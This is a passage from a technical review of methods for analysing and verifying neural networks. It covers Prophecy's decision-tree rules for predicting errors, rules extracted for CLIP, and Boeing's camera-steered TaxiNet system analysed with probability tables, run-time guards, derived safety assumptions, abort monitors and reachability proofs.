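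The same idea can help predict ordinary errors while a network is in use. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, trained a decision tree for each of several layers to separate right answers from wrong ones. For a new input, each tree votes on whether the network's answer is correct, and a tie counts as "uncertain". They compared this use of Prophecy with the tools DeepInfer and SelfChecker. DeepInfer generally performed best, although it could not process images until the researchers modified it. Only Prophecy handled both images and tables of data without changes.

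### Rules for a vision-language model

Gopinath and colleagues also tested Prophecy on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images with captions. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with captions such as "An image of a truck" and choosing the closest match. It misclassified 97 of 5,173 pictures of cars and trucks. The researchers recorded 263,168 activations from one point inside the model for each of those 97 pictures and for each of 400 that CLIP had classified correctly. Prophecy extracted rules for right and wrong answers from these activations in 81 seconds.

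| Rule predicts | Training precision | Training recall | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a wrong answer | 100% | 44% | 36% | 8% |
| a correct answer | 100% | 92% | 67% | 69% |

Both rules had perfect precision on the training data, but on the test data they did about as well as chance. The percentages imply a test set of 149 images, of which CLIP classified 100 correctly. Picking images at random would therefore give 67% precision for correct answers, the same as the rule's. The rule for wrong answers selected 11 images, 4 of which were errors. Separate rules for cars and trucks also identified only 4 of the 49 errors.

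The likely cause is overfitting. With 263,168 activations to choose from and only 348 training images, a decision tree can easily find thresholds that separate right from wrong answers by coincidence. Gopinath and colleagues consider the rules promising, but the experiment shows only that Prophecy can extract rules from a large model quickly. They did not try to verify these rules formally.

Earlier in 2025, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues used CLIP to analyse a different image classifier in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*. They learned a mapping from the classifier's internal representation of an image to CLIP's, so they could compare the representation with words such as "wheels" and "ears". For a truck, "wheels" should be a closer match than "ears". They recorded how often each of 324 such comparisons held for correctly and incorrectly classified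 images, then checked which group a new image resembled more. This identified misclassified and adversarial images with about 80% accuracy.

That method is also statistical and proves nothing about the classifier. But coincidental patterns are less likely among 324 comparisons than among 263,168 raw activations, and a person can see which concepts the classifier got wrong.

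## TaxiNet: analysing an aircraft that steers by camera

The analyses so far examine a network's output for a given input. When a network steers an aircraft, its output also affects its next input. Boeing's experimental TaxiNet system keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centre line of the taxiway. A camera takes a picture, and a neural network uses it to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and the angle of its heading. A controller steers using these estimates, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes another picture from the new position. In this closed-loop system, one wrong estimate may do no harm if the next one is right, but several in a row can take the aircraft off the taxiway.

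Boeing specified two safety properties. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, and its heading must stay within 35 degrees of the line's direction, because it would be hard to manoeuvre back from a larger angle.

The network has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. On average, its estimates are wrong by 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees. A proof about it would need a mathematical description of every picture the camera might take, in any weather and light, and nobody has one. Păsăreanu, Gopinath and colleagues published two analyses of TaxiNet in 2023, and neither verifies the network. One uses the network's measured error rates to calculate how likely the aircraft is to violate a safety property. The other derives a condition on the network's outputs that, in a model of the aircraft, makes a violation impossible.

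The analysis that derives this condition follows up on the 2018 white paper, in which Păsăreanu and colleagues proposed verifying the parts of such a system separately and combining the results. Their example was a car that must stop within three seconds of a traffic light turning red. One proof would show that the car stops in time whenever the network outputs "red". DeepSafe would supply the other proof by finding regions of images that the network always classifies as "red". But those regions cover only some of the images a car will meet, and the white paper left open how to use them to prove the whole car safe.

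### Replacing the camera and network with a table

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities, which they call a probabilistic abstraction. They divided the 16-metre width of the taxiway into five strips and the permitted headings into three ranges: left, straight and right. They then ran the network on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted its answers. The counts for heading were:

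| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

When the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, the probability of a correct estimate is therefore 4748/(4748 + 2139 + 148) = 0.675. A similar table covers position.

The researchers' counts don't quite support their statement that the network makes no "blatant" errors, such as mistaking one side of the centre line for the other. In the position table of the extended version, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), the network chose the wrong side for eight images. It also estimated "left" for 211 of the 1,972 images in which the aircraft was pointing right.

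In the model, the controller and the aircraft follow simple rules. For example, if a centred aircraft pointing straight ahead turns right, it moves one strip to the right and points right. Together with the tables, these rules form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. PRISM, a program for analysing such chains, computes the probability of reaching an error state within a given number of steps.

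Two steps are simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The network's most common mistake here is to estimate that the aircraft is pointing left, and the controller responds by turning right. The combinations of estimates that cause a right turn have a total probability of 0.266. The aircraft is now one strip to the right and pointing right, so a second right turn would take it past 35 degrees. The estimates that would cause this have a probability of 0.037. The chance of violating the heading property in this way is 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%.

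PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such paths, which took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps. The method works for a network of any size, because the size of the table depends only on the number of possible estimates.

### Rejecting doubtful images

The researchers then added a run-time guard, which checks the neuron values for each image and rejects those on which the network is probably wrong. They used Prophecy to learn rules from 5,554 other images, counting an estimate as wrong if it was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One rule, which sets eight conditions on neuron values, held for 755 of those images, and the network was wrong on all 755.

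If an image satisfies one of the selected rules, the system discards it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts and hands control to a fail-safe, such as the pilot. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed the guard, and the network did somewhat better on these:

| | All images | Images that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Correct strip | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Correct heading range | 70.0% | 76.0% |
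| Average position error | 1.19 m | 1.07 m |
| Average heading error | 7.9° | 6.4° |

A small gain in accuracy can make a larger difference to safety, because a violation usually takes more than one mistake. With the guard's probabilities, the two-step calculation above gives 0.4% instead of 1%. PRISM also computed a lower probability of violation for each of the two properties.

The chance of an abort within four steps was about one in a million. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the model treats each picture as independent of the others, and glare that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next one too.

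### How far to trust the probabilities

The tables contain estimates from a finite sample, so the true probabilities may differ. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used a tool called FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the probability of a violation. The intervals were narrower with the guard. FACT could not analyse more than four steps within two hours, and even for four steps the researchers had to leave out every kind of mistake that never occurred in the data. For example, the network never estimated "right" in 2,101 images from an aircraft pointing left, but the true probability of that mistake could still be as high as 0.14%, at 95% confidence. In the one case where they could compare results with and without these mistakes, the difference was very small.

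The confidence intervals account only for the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of images. The analysis assumes that the distribution of images never changes and that Boeing's images are a representative, independent sample from it. It also treats errors in position and heading as independent to keep the model simple. The researchers describe the result as an "average-case" analysis. Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities, and began retraining the network in response to the tables of errors.

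The assumption of a fixed distribution matters a great deal because the network's accuracy varies with the lighting. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues, including Gopinath and Păsăreanu, split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones. The network estimated the heading correctly for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. In the dark images where the aircraft was centred and pointing straight ahead, the network more often placed it in the centre pointing left (621 images) than got both estimates right (499).

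They built a separate table for each condition and calculated the probability of an error within 40 steps. The aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting in the centre and pointing straight ahead.

| Lighting | Worst-case probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

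The single table overstates the system's danger by a factor of ten in bright light and greatly understates it in the dark. Watson and colleagues also counted position and heading errors jointly, so they did not need to assume that the two were independent.

Their method can also handle lighting that changes unpredictably. If the probability of an error is at most ε in every 20-step stretch, whichever lighting condition applies, then it is at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k over k stretches. This requires each stretch to leave the aircraft in a state from which the same ε applies to the next, which they checked with a constraint solver. For TaxiNet, they proved the bound with ε = 0.306, which gives 52% after two stretches and 97% after ten. These are upper limits, and Watson and colleagues advise taking the numbers "with a grain of salt" because the model is so simplified. The analysis still relies on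 a fixed distribution within each lighting condition. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, a 2025 paper on similar systems, adds a step that validates the safety guarantee in a deployment setting.

### Deriving what the network must do

A probability of 3% is far too high for an aircraft, and even a low average can hide dangerous situations. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, looked for a guarantee that does not depend on error rates. They used assume-guarantee reasoning, which splits a proof about a system into two parts:

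1. The controller and the aircraft are safe whenever assumption A holds.
2. The camera and the network satisfy A.

If both are true, the whole system is safe. Nobody can prove the second statement for TaxiNet, but the researchers could compute A from the controller and the aircraft alone. They wanted A to be the weakest assumption, meaning the least restrictive condition on the network's estimates that still guarantees safety. A network keeps the aircraft safe if and only if it satisfies this condition.

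First they confirmed that the controller keeps the aircraft safe when every estimate is correct. They then adapted the algorithm that Păsăreanu had developed with Giannakopoulou and Barringer in 2002. It has five steps:

1. **Compose.** Combine the controller, the aircraft and the safety properties into one model, in which any violation leads to an error state. Hide all events except those that the assumption may mention, such as the network's estimates.
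2. **Propagate errors backwards.** If the aircraft can get from some state to the error state without another estimate from the network, treat that state as an error too, because no network could prevent the violation.
3. **Determinise.** Group together the states that the same sequence of visible events can lead to. If any state in a group is an error, the whole group counts as one.
4. **Complete.** Send every sequence of events that can never happen to a harmless extra state, so that the assumption places no restriction on it.
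5. **Remove the error state.** The sequences that remain are exactly the safe ones, and they make up the assumption.

If the visible events include both the true states and the estimates, the result of the third step also yields local specifications, which list the acceptable estimates for each true state. The researchers illustrate them with a coarser model that has three strips (left, centre and right) and three headings.

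Suppose that the aircraft is in the right strip and pointing right. Going straight would take it off the taxiway, and turning right would take it past 35 degrees, so it must turn left. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates:

- right strip, pointing right
- right strip, pointing straight
- centre strip, pointing right

Only the first is correct, but the other two are harmless because they produce the same command. The other six estimates lead to a violation. Repeating this for every state that the aircraft can reach gives:

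| True state | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, straight | any | 9 |
| Centre, pointing left | straight, right | 6 |
| Centre, pointing right | straight, left | 6 |
| Left strip, straight | straight, right | 6 |
| Right strip, straight | straight, left | 6 |
| Left strip, pointing left | right | 3 |
| Right strip, pointing right | left | 3 |

Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how safe the network is. According to the error rates in the paper's appendix, when the aircraft is in the right strip and pointing right, the network gets both estimates correct only 31% of the time, if the errors are independent. It still produces the necessary left turn 74% of the time, which means a violation in about one case in four.

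Păsăreanu and colleagues suggested testing and training networks against local specifications instead of requiring the exact state, but had not yet tried this. Boeing was using the specifications to help work out its requirements for the network.

### A monitor that aborts

The assumption can also serve as a safety monitor, which watches the sequence of estimates during operation and aborts before the controller acts on a dangerous one. This version of the assumption can mention only estimates, because if the system knew its true position, it would not need the network. The monitors are small:

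| Strips | States in the controller and aircraft model | States in the monitor | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 81.5 s |

The monitors are this large because they can track the aircraft's true position, which points to a weakness in the model: it assumes that the aircraft starts from a known position and carries out every command exactly. Since the network's estimates determine those commands, the monitor can work out where the aircraft is even when the estimates are wrong. With three strips and three headings, the aircraft can reach seven of the nine combinations, and the monitor has one state for each of the seven. With 101 strips, the monitor has 301 states for 303 combinations.

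This is dead reckoning, which means calculating a position from past movements. It works perfectly in the model, but a gust of wind or a slipping tyre would move a real aircraft away from the position the monitor has calculated. The guarantee holds for any network, however bad, but only if the aircraft moves exactly as the model does.

The monitor also keeps the system safe by stopping it, so it is useless in practice if the network is poor. The researchers used PRISM to calculate the probability of an abort, which tended towards 1 as the run became longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network. With the error rates in the appendix, an aircraft that starts in the centre and points straight ahead has about an 8% chance of aborting by the second picture.

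In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, again including Păsăreanu, took a different approach that allows for unpredictable movement. They simulated a small robot on a taxiway, with a small probability that wind or a faulty actuator would change the effect of a command. Their network outputs a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. They used labelled images to calibrate the set so that it should contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A "shield" then allows a command only if it is safe enough for every state in the set.

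If no command qualifies, the robot is stuck. Raising the probability from 95% to 99% or 99.5% produced larger sets, so the robot failed less often but got stuck more often. At 95%, it completed its run more often than a robot with an ordinary network and shield. Scarbro and colleagues have not proved a limit on the probability of failure over a whole run. Even their guarantee for a single step holds only if the calibration images come from the same distribution as the images the shielded robot encounters.

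### Other routes to the same problem

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (2022), Hsieh, Li and colleagues combined elements of both TaxiNet analyses. For each part of the state space, they used data to find the network's typical estimate and then computed the largest range around it that would keep the vehicle safe. A model that always stays within these ranges is safe by construction, but testing is needed to check whether the real network does. In simulations of a road vehicle and a farm robot, more than 90% of the network's estimates fell within the range in some parts of the state space. Estimates could often fall outside it when the vehicle was in the middle of its lane and pointing straight ahead, where mistakes matter least.

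None of these methods proves anything about the network itself. Cai, Fan and Bak, in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (2025), included the network in the proof by replacing the camera with a second neural network that generates pictures of the taxiway. A verifier can then analyse the generator and the steering network together. For steering, they used TinyTaxiNet, a network from a 2022 study by Katz and colleagues that is much smaller than Boeing's 24-layer network. Together, TinyTaxiNet and the generator have eight layers. TinyTaxiNet also appears in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026).

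Cai and colleagues computed all the states that the aircraft could reach from any starting position within 10 metres of the centre line and any heading within 10 degrees of straight. Over 26 simulated seconds, the set of reachable states shrank to a stable region near the centre line. The method used in the 2022 study gave a region 175% larger, because it overestimated the possible movements at each step. This worst-case result covers the network as well as the controller, but only for pictures that the generator can produce. Cai and colleagues point out that safety with generated pictures does not guarantee safety in the real world.
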